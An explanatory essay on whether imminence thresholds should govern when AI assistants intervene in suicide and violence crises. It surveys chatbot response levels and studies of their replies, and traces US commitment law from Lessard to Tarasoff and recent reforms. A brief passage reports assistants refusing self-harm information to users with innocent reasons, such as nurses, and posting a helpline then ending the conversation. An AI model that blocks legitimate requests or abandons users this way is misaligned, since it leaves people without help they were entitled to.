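# Whether imminence thresholds should govern when AI assistants intervene in crises

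## What is an imminence threshold, and what can an AI assistant do in a crisis?

An imminence threshold is a rule that permits or requires someone to act on a danger only when they expect serious harm very soon. US states began writing such rules into mental health law around 1970 to determine when the state may detain a person for mental illness without consent. Clinicians and crisis lines use similar tests. The companies behind AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) have since adopted the idea, because users tell these systems that they want to die or hurt someone, and the companies have to decide how to respond.

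An intervention here is anything an assistant or its operator does because a person may be in danger. Asking "Are you thinking about suicide?" and calling the police are both interventions. An imminence threshold can apply to one and not the other. For example, a company might let its model ask the question whenever a user sounds low, but call the police only if harm looks hours away. Much of the argument over imminence is therefore about which interventions the threshold should control.

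### Likelihood, severity, time and evidence

Any rule for intervening has to weigh four separate things: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, how soon it would come, and how good the evidence is. In ordinary speech "high risk" can mean any of them.

How soon a harm would happen doesn't determine how likely or grave it is. Suppose a man says he will end his life once his mother has died, and her doctors give her another year or two. His own word is evidence of a likely and grave harm, but that harm is a long way off, so a strict imminence threshold would exclude his case. Now suppose a student types at midnight that one more page of her textbook will kill her before morning. Read literally, she describes a harm only hours away, but it is very unlikely. Her case would still meet the threshold unless the rule also required some likelihood and decent evidence.

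A probability of suicide means little without a time period. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center. Litman estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. If the risk were spread evenly over two years, four in a hundred would come to about 1 in 18,000 on any one day. Real risk rises and falls, and an imminence threshold relies on someone being able to identify the days when it peaks.

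Evidence matters separately from the estimated chance of harm because the same estimate can rest on different kinds of evidence. A user's plain statement and a score from a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) might both suggest a one-in-ten chance of harm, but few people would send police to the user's home on the score alone.

Written rules often combine several of these elements in one phrase. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in August 2025 that it may go to the police when human reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz. "Imminent" specifies the timing and "serious physical harm" the severity, while the reviewers check the evidence. The sentence gives no figure for likelihood, so the reviewers have to choose their own.

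### Suicidal ideation and slow-building risk

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to active thoughts with a plan. Clinicians often grade it with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) adapted that scale to write opening messages to test chatbots. "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up" represented passive ideation, and "I have thought about killing myself" represented active ideation. At the level they called intent, the simulated user expressed some readiness to act, with or without a specific plan.

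The grades are based on how far a person's thinking has progressed. Only the highest grade involves timing, because a person at that level may name a day. People also don't move up the scale steadily. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that someone can move toward crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within a single conversation.

Slow-building risk is danger that shows in a pattern over days, weeks or many messages, though no single message signals an emergency. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how a request that looks ordinary can mean something different when read alongside earlier signs of distress, which may be in a separate conversation. An imminence threshold fits such cases badly because the person applying it needs some sign that harm is imminent.

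### The response levels

The table orders the interventions available to an assistant and its operator by how much each reduces the user's privacy, liberty and trust.

| Response level | Who acts | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply and direct question | The model | An awkward moment; irritation if the question is off the mark |
| Helpline details | The model, or a banner the company adds | Almost no privacy, though some users feel brushed off |
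| Refusal of dangerous information | The model | The information, which some users want for harmless reasons |
| Human review | The company | Privacy: a stranger reads the conversation |
| Alert to a parent or chosen contact | The company | Control over who knows |
| Police | The company | Privacy, and possibly liberty or physical safety |

The one large step in this ladder is from refusal to human review. Everything up to and including refusal happens inside the conversation, where the user can see it, but from human review onward another person learns something the user may not have told anyone.

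**Supportive reply and direct question.** Suicide prevention courses for lay people teach them to ask directly about suicidal thoughts. Chatbots do this less reliably than they give out phone numbers. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, each beginning with the user disclosing suicidal thoughts. The chatbot's first reply urged the user to seek outside help in 99.7% of conversations and asked about the user's safety in 72.6%.

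Asking also brings out what people do not volunteer. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) reports a trial of Sona, a mental health chatbot. In the trial's second phase, 172 of 650 participants set off 284 risk alerts over 30 days. Only 50 of the alerts came from something said in conversation; the rest came from a questionnaire item about thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead. The numbers would not carry over to ChatGPT's users, because the item is broad and that phase took only people with at least mild symptoms, but the gap between asking people and waiting for them to bring it up is still large.

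**Helpline details** are now close to universal, and users approve of them. It is less clear whether they lead people to seek help. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had turned to a chatbot for emotional support. Of those whose chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help, 97.9% said it should do so. Yet the suggestion had no detectable link with contacting a professional (an odds ratio of 1.09, where 1 means no difference). Users whose chatbot had suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. These are correlations based on users' recollections, so they cannot show that one suggestion works and the other fails. Saltz and Leibowicz also worry that a system that posts a number and ends the conversation may in effect abandon the person.

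**Refusal of dangerous information.** OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for suicide or self-harm and to show local crisis resources instead, according to its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). This mostly disadvantages people with an innocent reason to ask, such as nurses or crime novelists, who don't get an answer and may feel suspected.

**Human review.** When OpenAI's systems detect a user who seems to be planning to harm others, a small team reads the conversation and can ban the account, as OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains. People also review some alerts about self-harm before they are sent. Users lose privacy even if the reviewer takes no action. One former reviewer felt as if she read people's diaries for a living, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. The article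 also describes a tiny group unable to keep up with the volume.

**Alert to a parent or chosen contact.** Since May 2026, an adult can name one person as a Trusted Contact in ChatGPT. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with that person. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and suggests checking in, but includes none of the chat. The user keeps some control because they chose the contact and ChatGPT warns them before any alert.

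Teenagers have less say, because the alert goes to a parent whose account is linked to theirs. The alert may also fail to arrive. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert came. OpenAI disputes the test. A spokesperson said that alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, and that most of the testing may have finished by then. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.

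**Police.** In a law enforcement referral, a company reports a user to the police on its own initiative. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no leading AI company that made such referrals over self-harm, and OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not making them. At Sona, a specialised service, clinicians phone the user, bring in an emergency contact where appropriate, and ask local emergency services for a welfare check if they cannot otherwise confirm that the user is safe.

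The harms here are the most serious on the ladder, and people fear them long before anyone makes a call. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric ward against their will, and members of some minority groups have reason to fear violence from the police. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21.3% of participants said they turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him if the hospital admitted her.

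The same participants ranked six possible replies to a statement of suicidal thoughts. From the rankings, the researchers calculated a score that was positive when people preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued conversation. This preference was weakest among the people most likely to be the focus of an intervention. The score was +1.30 for people with no suicidal ideation in the past year, +0.54 for those with some, and +0.07 for those with two or more markers of risk.

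### How many people this concerns

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people, the basis for Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*. No newer estimate seems to have come out, and Varadarajan and colleagues were still citing 0.15% in November 2026. Google had released no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot as of May 2026, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

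OpenAI warned that the estimate might change materially as methods improved, and that because these events are so rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people who are fine than people in danger. Estimates also depend heavily on definitions. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 620,699 ChatGPT conversations by whether they concerned mental health. They counted 0.21% under a strict definition and 4.90% under a loose one.

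Even if OpenAI's figure is twice too high, that still leaves 600,000 people a week at one company, far more than a small team can read about, let alone refer to anyone. They have to be sorted somehow, and whether harm is imminent is an obvious criterion. Some of these people also tell no one but the chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died.

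The 0.15% also counts only explicit signs of planning or intent. A user who never says anything explicit falls outside it.

### Neil's six weeks

Neil is an invented example of such a user. He is 46, lives alone with a dog, and lost his job as a warehouse manager in the spring. He uses a general-purpose assistant most evenings, and months ago he named his sister as his trusted contact.

In the first week he asks for help with job applications and mentions that he is sleeping badly. In the second week he asks for polite excuses to miss a friend's birthday and then to put off his sister's visit. By the third week he has stopped applying for jobs. He writes that his sister has lent him money twice and would have an easier life if she didn't have him to worry about. In the fourth week he says he cannot picture next year, and he changes the subject when the assistant replies with sympathy. In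 the fifth week he asks for help with an advertisement to rehome his dog and with a list of his bills and passwords. In the sixth week he sounds more cheerful and says he feels calmer than he has in months. He thanks the assistant for its company and asks for help with a long letter telling his sister how good she has been to him.

He never mentions suicide, and every request could have an innocent explanation. For example, he might have taken a job overseas that does not allow dogs. But Glasner and colleagues gave Sona a list of indirect warning signs that includes hopelessness, a sense of being a burden, withdrawal, giving things away and sudden calm after depression. They told Sona to ask a direct safety question when such signs appear together.

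Of the four parts of the analysis, only severity is clear in Neil's case, since the harm in question is his death. The likelihood is higher than for most users, but nobody can say by how much. The evidence is a set of weak signs that point the same way. He has given no date or plan, so a reviewer bound by a strict imminence threshold would have no grounds to act in any of the six weeks, and his sister would hear nothing. A direct question in the third week would have been briefly awkward for him, but he might have answered it and given the assistant much better evidence than it had.

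## How did "imminent danger" become a legal test?

An American state can detain someone for mental illness under *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), its power to care for people who cannot look after themselves, or under the police power, which lets it protect the public from dangerous people. *Addington v. Texas* (Burger, 1979), a US Supreme Court opinion, recognised both. An imminence threshold suits the police power fairly well but suits *parens patriae* badly, since a person too ill to feed himself may need help for months without any single emergency. The threshold came from efforts by legislators and judges in the 1960s and 1970s to put firm limits on *parens patriae*.

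### Commitment before the 1960s

The earliest American commitment laws were narrow. A New York statute of 1788 let two justices lock up the "furiously madd" if it was dangerous to leave them free, and left everyone else to the care of friends and relatives. *Lessard v. Schmidt*, a 1972 federal ruling on Wisconsin's commitment law, traced how this limit gradually disappeared.

In 1845 Josiah Oakes, a patient in a Massachusetts asylum, asked a court to free him. He had become engaged to a young woman of poor reputation a few days after his wife died, and those who wanted him confined said he had hallucinations and was of unsound mind in business. The judges ruled that the state could confine people who would endanger themselves or others, but only for as long as the necessity lasted, and they left him in the asylum.

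Over the next century, many states stopped requiring danger for commitment. According to the California Assembly Health and Judiciary Committees' *The Lanterman-Petris-Short Act* (2021), the National Institute of Mental Health published a draft law in 1951 that returned commitment decisions to doctors, and many states followed it. Wisconsin defined mental illness as disease so serious that a person "requires care and treatment for his own welfare, or the welfare of others". A judge could commit anyone who met that definition and seemed a proper subject for custody and treatment.

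Wisconsin's rule was a broad need-for-treatment standard, which lets the state commit a person without proof of near-term danger if they are deteriorating or unable to seek care. Such laws affected many people. In 1963, US mental institutions held 679,000 patients, compared with 250,000 inmates in state and federal prisons.

In 1964, Congress made danger the standard for commitment in the District of Columbia. Under this standard, known as the dangerousness criterion, the state must show that a person is likely to harm themselves or others, but not how soon. Some laws also require the harm to be imminent.

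### California's series of holds

California's reform began with *The Dilemma of Mental Commitments in California*, a November 1966 legislative report that framed the next year's debate, as the Center for Health Journalism recounts in *The forgotten report that upended mental health care in California*. The report aimed to end lifetime commitments, give patients due process rights and set specific criteria for psychiatric holds, according to the advocacy group Disability Rights California. The legislature passed the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act in August 1967.

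The act replaced open-ended commitment with a series of time-limited holds. The first three rows of the table come from the act's text as it stood in 1972, reproduced in the Nevada Senate Committee on Health, Welfare and State Institutions' *Minutes of Meeting #10* (1973). The last row follows the California Assembly committees' 2021 description.

| Hold | Longest duration | What someone must find |
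|---|---|---|
| First hold (section 5150) | 72 hours | Danger to self or others, or grave disability |
| Intensive treatment (5250) | 14 days | The same, and the person has not accepted voluntary treatment |
| Further treatment of suicidal people (5260) | 14 more days | A suicide threat or attempt, and a continuing "imminent threat" of suicide |
| Further treatment of people dangerous to others (5300) | 180 days | Actual, attempted or seriously threatened physical harm to someone, and a "demonstrated danger" of more |

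A police officer could therefore start a hold without any finding that harm was imminent. For a suicidal person, imminence became a condition only after about 17 days in hospital, when staff wanted to keep them for another 14 days. The drafters set stricter conditions for longer detentions.

A person counted as "gravely disabled" if a mental disorder or chronic alcoholism left them unable to feed, clothe or house themselves. This preserved part of the state's older power to care for people who could not care for themselves. A man who had stopped eating and was sleeping outdoors could qualify even if he had never threatened anyone and had no wish to die.

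The act did not define "danger to self", so counties interpreted it differently. CAMFT, the California therapists' association, describes one county that looks for threats or actions showing an intent to die or cause serious injury. Another also counts disregard for one's own safety "to the point where injury is imminent". Imminence therefore became part of the test for a first hold in some places through local interpretation. Under the current statute, in a copy from Riverside University Health System, anyone deciding on a first hold must not consider only "the danger of imminent harm". Legislators probably added this because some people had read the original act as requiring imminent danger.

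### Lessard and "immediate harm"

The strictest test came from Wisconsin. In October 1971 two police officers picked up Alberta Lessard in front of her home near Milwaukee and took her to a mental health center. Over the next two weeks a county judge, Christ Seraphim, authorised or extended her detention three times without notifying her or anyone acting for her. She had to find her own lawyer. After 26 days she got a full hearing. All the evidence that she had attempted suicide was hearsay, and a hospital psychiatrist testified that she had no present suicidal tendencies. She asked to go home and offered to accept outpatient treatment. Seraphim committed her for 30 more days and gave no reason except that she was mentally ill.

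Lessard sued on behalf of every adult Wisconsin was holding under the same law. The three federal judges who heard the case found the state's procedures unconstitutional, and Sprecher wrote their opinion. He started from a remark the Supreme Court had made about the Wisconsin statute earlier that year, in *Humphrey v. Cady*. The justices had written that a person's potential for harm must be "great enough to justify such a massive curtailment of liberty".

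That phrase contains nothing about time, but Sprecher inferred from it that the state must prove an "extreme likelihood" that the person would do "immediate harm" if left free. He also wanted the finding to rest on "a recent overt act, attempt or threat to do substantial harm". He was stricter about suicide, where even a past attempt was not enough unless the person was in immediate danger of further self-harm on the day of the hearing. The state had to prove all of this beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction.

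Sprecher's main reason was the harm that commitment caused. People found mentally ill in Wisconsin could not vote, drive or serve on a jury, and they struggled afterwards to find work or rent a home. He cited a yearly death rate of 91.8 per 1,000 among resident mental patients, against 9.5 in the general population, though he accepted that the patients' age explained part of the gap. He also quoted a law review's argument that no law would allow the state to lock up a man because a sociologist thought him 80% likely to commit a felony, yet courts routinely accepted a psychiatrist's recommendation on similar grounds.

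Sprecher also thought that people with mental illnesses should be as free to refuse a hospital bed as people with physical ones, unless the state could prove that the illness had left them unable to decide. Capacity to decide is a different test from danger, and a person can lose that capacity slowly. He did not develop the point, and his holding still required the state to prove danger.

The Supreme Court vacated the judgment twice, and the district court reinstated it in 1976, according to the Treatment Advocacy Center's summary, *Lessard v. Schmidt*. The advocacy group holds that the case "transformed mental health law", but the ruling directly governed only Wisconsin, and judges elsewhere were free to disagree. In *United States Ex Rel. Mathew v. Nelson* (1978), plaintiffs challenged an Illinois law because it did not require a recent overt act, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern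 District of Illinois upheld the law.

### The Supreme Court required less

In 1957 a Florida judge committed Kenneth Donaldson, whose father thought he had delusions, to a state hospital for "care, maintenance, and treatment". He stayed there for nearly 15 years. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, Stewart (1975) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that the evidence showed Donaldson had never harmed anyone or been suicidal, and had supported himself for some 14 years before his commitment. A halfway house offered to take him, and a college friend asked four times for Donaldson to be released into his care, but the superintendent, J. B. O'Connor, refused every time.

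The justices held that a state cannot, without some further reason, confine "a nondangerous individual who is capable of surviving safely in freedom", whether alone or with help from willing family or friends. They did not specify how soon harm must be expected for a person to count as dangerous. Stewart added in a footnote that a person can be "dangerous to himself" even without a foreseeable risk of suicide if he is helpless to avoid the ordinary hazards of life outside an institution. Such helplessness usually develops over months.

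People often cite *O'Connor* for the rule that the Constitution forbids commitment without danger, and the California Assembly committees read it that way. But Stewart was more cautious, saying the Court did not need to decide whether a state may confine a harmless person to treat them. Chief Justice Warren Burger defended the caring power in a separate opinion. He wrote that some people cannot function in society and will come to real harm without a sheltered place to live, and that he was not prepared to say a legislature could do nothing for them.

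Four years later Burger wrote for the Court in *Addington*. Police had arrested Frank Addington for threatening his mother. He had been in and out of Texas hospitals since 1969 and had escaped several times, and two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous to himself and others. Addington admitted that he was ill but denied that he was dangerous. The Court required the state to prove its case by "clear and convincing" evidence, which is stricter than the "more likely than not" standard used in most civil cases but less strict than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt that Sprecher had demanded.

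Burger doubted that a psychiatrist could ever prove future danger to the criminal standard. In a criminal trial, letting a guilty person go is much better than convicting an innocent one. Unlike Sprecher, Burger did not think the same held for commitment, because a very ill person whom the court sends home stays ill and gets no treatment.

Addington's jury had to decide whether he needed hospitalization "for his own welfare and protection or the protection of others". Burger did not object that this standard did not require the danger to be imminent, and he observed that the grounds for commitment may vary from state to state. *Lessard* was thus the only one of these rulings to make imminence a general condition of commitment. States could adopt the test, but the Supreme Court never required them to, and many have since loosened their rules.

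### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

A second line of law concerns people who learn of a danger and have to decide whether to tell anyone. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California clinic in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman when she returned from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit him. Officers detained him briefly but let him go because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then ordered staff to take no further action to detain him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months after he told the psychologist of his plan.

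Those are the parents' allegations, which the California Supreme Court took as true to decide whether they could sue. *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (Tobriner, 1976) held that they could. A therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient "presents a serious danger of violence to another" must use reasonable care to protect the foreseeable victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else.

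The duty depends on how serious the danger is and whether the therapist can foresee the victim, not on whether the danger is imminent. Imminence could hardly have been required on these facts, because Poddar spoke of an act that depended on the victim's return home at the end of the summer. OpenAI's test for going to the police is narrower because it requires an imminent threat. A reviewer who took "imminent" literally might have passed over Poddar's statement in August.

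The American Psychiatric Association told the court that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. Tobriner largely accepted this, but he pointed out that uncertainty matters less when the response is milder. The court had recently required proof beyond a reasonable doubt before the state could confine someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. A warning takes away nobody's liberty, so it needs less certainty, and he called some unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save. He also told therapists not to reveal threats routinely, since patients make many and carry out few. He said they should disclose a confidence only when necessary to avert danger, and then as discreetly as possible.

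Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because these therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He objected to holding therapists liable for failing to predict violence that their colleagues would have predicted, because nobody in the profession could predict violence reliably.

State legislatures later narrowed the duty. Under a 1985 California statute, therapists are liable only if the patient has told them of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The duty now begins with something the patient said, which spares therapists most of the guesswork that worried Mosk. California's statute does not require the harm to be imminent, but some other states' laws do. Arizona's, for example, covers explicit threats of imminent serious harm.

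Tobriner's reasoning also depended on the relationship between therapist and patient. The campus police knew about Poddar too, but the court found that they had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no comparable relationship with either her or Poddar. His opinion does not settle whether a chatbot company has that kind of relationship with its users.

### What imminence is supposed to achieve

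What officials did without an imminence threshold shows why one is useful. Seraphim committed Lessard on very little evidence, which included her belief that Communists had infiltrated the National Education Association. O'Connor said that Donaldson could not have made a "successful adjustment" outside the hospital, but at the trial he could not remember why he had thought so. The rules were loose enough to let both men act on an impression. An imminence threshold requires an official to state what harm is coming and how soon, which a lawyer can challenge and events can disprove. The danger becomes hard to call imminent after a month in which nothing happens, so officials could hardly have kept Donaldson in hospital for 15 years under such a rule.

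The limit is less strict than it sounds, though, because Sprecher never defined "immediate" in hours or days, and California's section on suicidal patients doesn't define "imminent" that way either. Officials therefore regained some of the discretion they had lost over a patient's "welfare", since they could decide how soon the harm had to be expected.

Laws that require imminence also tend to require firm evidence. Under *Lessard*, the state had to point to something the person had recently done or said, which is a good protection against detention on a diagnosis alone. But that protection comes from requiring an act, which lawmakers can do without requiring that the harm be close. California's 180-day hold depends on past violence or a serious threat. The justices in *Addington* raised the standard of proof without changing the rules on timing. Requiring a recent act also excludes people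 who are in danger but have done nothing an outsider would find alarming. Neil, with his dog to rehome and his list of passwords, would probably be one of them.

The more interesting argument is about necessity, since detention is justified only if nothing milder would prevent the harm. When the harm is months away, there is time to try outpatient treatment or a stay with a relative. When it is hours away, there may be time only for a locked ward. An official who waits until harm is imminent will therefore usually have run out of gentler options. On this view, imminence matters mainly as a quick substitute for the slower, more awkward question of whether anything else would work.

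Besides immediate danger, Sprecher required that full-time hospitalization be a last resort. Whoever recommended it had to prove which alternatives existed, which of them they had investigated, and why those were unsuitable. The alternatives he listed included day treatment, a nursing home, a community clinic, and the custody of a friend or relative. Lessard's own hearing shows why this second requirement matters. Even if she had been in immediate danger that morning, outpatient treatment might have kept her safe. She had offered to accept it, but Seraphim never asked whether it would be enough.

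### The comparison with self-defence

Intervention can also be necessary before a danger is imminent, if the chance to prevent it is about to disappear. The same problem arises in self-defence law, which traditionally allows deadly force only against an imminent attack. The reason is much the same as in commitment, because the person under threat can usually leave or call the police before that point.

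Long-term domestic abuse is a hard case for that reasoning. In one hypothetical, a husband has beaten his wife for ten years. She has left twice, and each time he found her and hurt her more badly. The police have come several times and left. On a Thursday he tells her that he will kill her on Saturday, when the children are at their grandmother's, and she has good reason to believe him. That night he falls asleep. The attack is two days off, so it is not imminent in the ordinary sense. By Saturday it will be, but he will be awake and much stronger than she is. If Thursday night is her last chance to defend herself, a rule that requires an imminent attack would make her wait until she no longer can.

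Defenders of the traditional rule reply that she may be wrong to think nothing else would work. A shelter or a court order might protect her this time, and a terrified person is badly placed to judge. He may also never carry out his threat. If she kills him before he starts, she is killing him for something he has only said he will do, and nobody can undo it if she is mistaken.

These are strong reasons for caution about killing, but the first is a doubt about necessity and the second a doubt about likelihood. Neither makes the difference between two days and two minutes matter in itself. Timing would matter in itself if, as some argue, force against someone who has not yet begun to attack is not defence at all. That argument depends on there being an attacker who might still choose otherwise, so it has little bearing on a person who is a danger only to himself. For suicide, at least, imminence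 looks like a proxy for necessity that works only when gentler options stay open until late.

How much that failure matters depends on the step someone is considering. The man who says he will end his life once his mother has died may be talking about something a year or two away. An imminence threshold correctly rules out detaining him tonight, because there is plenty of time to try other things. He could get treatment for depression, have regular conversations about how he is coping, and perhaps agree to tell a brother. If these steps also had to wait until his death was imminent, the year would pass without anyone trying them. The argument from necessity gives no reason to delay them, since under it officials should try milder measures first, and asking him how he is coping is among the mildest.

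## What happened when the law moved away from imminence?

Psychiatrists in Wisconsin objected to the strict new commitment rules soon after they took effect. Darold Treffert, who directed the Mental Health Institute in Winnebago, gave the objection its lasting phrase in the title of a 1973 letter, *Dying With Their Rights On*. The letter described three people in Wisconsin who died soon after petitions for their commitment had failed. His longer 1974 article of the same title, in an American Medical Association magazine, mentioned a number of such deaths since the law had changed.

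Several legislatures have since loosened their imminence requirements. The results give some support to Treffert's complaint that help came too late, but little to the idea that detaining more people makes them safer.

### The complaint about waiting

Suppose a man with schizophrenia stops taking his medication in January. By March he has stopped washing and is sleeping in his car. His parents have seen this twice before, and both times it ended in a crisis. A court bound by a strict imminence threshold would have to wait until a third crisis was close, which may be too late.

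Campaigners still make this argument. The Cicero Institute's *Redefine Statutory Definition of Dangerousness* calls the months before a breakdown a "downward spiral" and objects that most states make courts and clinicians wait for a harmful act, or for the moment just before one. That isn't true of the law in California, New York, Washington or Pennsylvania, which also commit people who cannot care for themselves. But it does match what many families report, and this gap between the statutes and families' accounts is a recurring problem in this area of law.

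Some psychiatrists would drop the danger requirement altogether. They think it discriminates against people with mental illnesses, because a very ill person who refuses treatment goes untreated unless he also seems dangerous. They also argue that because nobody can reliably pick out the few patients who will become violent, the requirement means detaining many people who would never have hurt anyone.

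Hoffman, who taught psychiatry and law at the University of Virginia, accepted that some patients desperately needed a hospital. He agreed that they should not die with their rights on, but said they should not "live with their rights off" either.

Treffert's cases prove that people sometimes die after a court declines to commit them, but not how often this happens or whether it happened less under the old law. They also show only the more visible kind of error. A death after a failed petition makes the newspapers, while a person whom the state holds for a month without good reason goes home and looks for work unnoticed. Anyone counting only the deaths would conclude that the threshold should be lower, no matter how low it already was.

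*Effects of the Dangerousness Standard in Civil Commitment* disputes the claim that danger tests abandon people who are ill but not violent. It examined a large statewide sample of people facing commitment. Many had done nothing violent, and often the danger was to themselves. Many of the files contained no allegation of dangerous behaviour. Judges and doctors were evidently interpreting the standard broadly. But the sample includes only people whose cases reached the commitment process, so it leaves out the families Treffert's supporters worry about, those whom a clinic or a police officer had turned away.

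The effect of the laws is also hard to separate from the effect of losing hospital beds. American states closed 84% of their state hospital beds between 1970 and 2018, according to *The Pendulum Swings from Deinstitutionalization to Expanded Civil Commitment* (2026), a review in a journal of psychiatry and law. The community clinics meant to replace them were often underfunded. A man sleeping in his car in 1985 might have been there because a judge thought he wasn't dangerous enough to commit, but he might also have been there because the hospital had no bed for him, and a looser law wouldn't have helped with that.

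### Washington broadens its law

Washington State was an early test of a looser law. Its 1973 statute allowed commitment if a mental disorder made serious harm likely or left a person "gravely disabled", meaning in danger of serious physical harm because he could not meet his essential needs. Families and clinicians complained that they could not get people committed. In 1979 legislators widened the definition of grave disability and counted property destruction as serious harm, as Durham and Carr explain in *Use of Summons in Involuntary Civil Commitment* (1985). The revision was meant to make it easier to hospitalise people who needed care but were not imminently dangerous, according to *Implications of Need-for-Treatment Laws*.

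Durham and Pierce (1986) studied data from the state hospitals and the records of commitment authorities in Washington's two largest counties. Involuntary hospitalizations rose, and voluntary patients virtually disappeared from the state hospitals. By 1980 those hospitals were overcrowded, and the one serving the western half of the state had to cap its admissions at 90% of capacity. The most likely explanation is that the legislature made more people eligible for a bed without providing more beds, and patients with a court order were admitted ahead of people who had asked for help.

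Durham and Pierce compared the years before and after a change in the law, which is a weak design if something else was changing at the same time. Something else was changing here, because they found that involuntary admissions rose just before the new law as well as just after it. *A Ten-Year Study of Civil Commitments in Washington State*, which followed every commitment in one mid-sized county from 1974, also found an early rise, with 72-hour detentions and 14-day commitments starting to climb a year before legislators passed the broader criteria. The people making the decisions were already detaining more people under the old wording, perhaps because the public mood that produced the law had reached them too, or perhaps because they expected the law and acted early.

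The ten-year study also gives reason to doubt that short detentions solve much. Twenty-one percent of the patients were detained more than once, and they accounted for 45% of all detentions in the county.

A Washington court case shows how an imminence rule meant to protect people can backfire. A county mental health professional could detain someone immediately in an emergency. In less urgent cases, the professional could issue a summons that gave the person 24 hours to report to a treatment centre. Mary Ann Harris received such a summons shortly before midnight one Friday, based on an affidavit in which her 67-year-old mother described a physical confrontation between them. Nobody had interviewed Harris or tried to persuade her to come in voluntarily.

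In 1982 the state's supreme court ruled that this violated her right to due process. Since a summons was by definition not for emergencies, a judge had time to check first whether the person was probably dangerous and whether something less restrictive would do. That seems sensible, but the ruling did not change emergency detention. A professional could still detain a person for 72 hours without a judge if that professional decided the danger was imminent.

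Durham and Carr predicted that the summons would fall out of use and that staff would treat the same cases as emergencies. Local professionals told them that this had already begun. Before the ruling, staff had used the summons for patients they knew well and trusted to go home, pack a bag and turn up at the hospital. Durham and Carr could not measure the change because their data stopped before the ruling, but people will judge more cases imminent when doing so removes the paperwork. A company would create the same incentive if it let its reviewers act only on "imminent" threats and gave them no milder way to respond to cases that worried them.

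### Grave disability in New York and California

Recent American reforms mostly expand the grounds for intervention that do not depend on danger in the ordinary sense. New York's began with a change of practice. In 2022, after a series of violent crimes by people with mental illnesses, New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, told police and outreach workers to take people for psychiatric evaluation if they seemed mentally ill and unable to meet their basic needs, even if they had done nothing dangerous recently. City officials interpreted the existing statutory phrase "likely to result in serious harm" to cover these cases.

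State legislators made that reading explicit in 2025. A "substantial risk of harm" can now include an inability to meet one's needs for food, shelter or medical care. Governor Kathy Hochul paired the change with money for psychiatric beds, supportive housing and crisis services. The New York Civil Liberties Union feared that officials would use the wider power too broadly. Other critics said the state lacked services more than legal powers, and more than 800 people were already waiting for court-ordered outpatient care.

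California has better evidence on that last point. In 2020 the state auditor examined how Los Angeles, San Francisco and Shasta counties were applying the Lanterman-Petris-Short Act. The auditor found no evidence to support broadening the criteria for commitment, but did find problems with what happened after people were held. People under commitment waited an average of 345 days for a state hospital bed. Only 9% of those who had been through five or more short holds were in the intensive outpatient programmes meant for them. These people had already met the existing criteria at least five times, so it is hard to see how broader criteria would have helped them.

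California's Senate Bill 43, enacted in 2023, allows commitment for a severe substance use disorder alone and extends the definition of "gravely disabled" to people who cannot keep themselves safe or get necessary medical care. Several counties, including Los Angeles, delayed applying it because they expected lawsuits and had nowhere to treat the additional patients.

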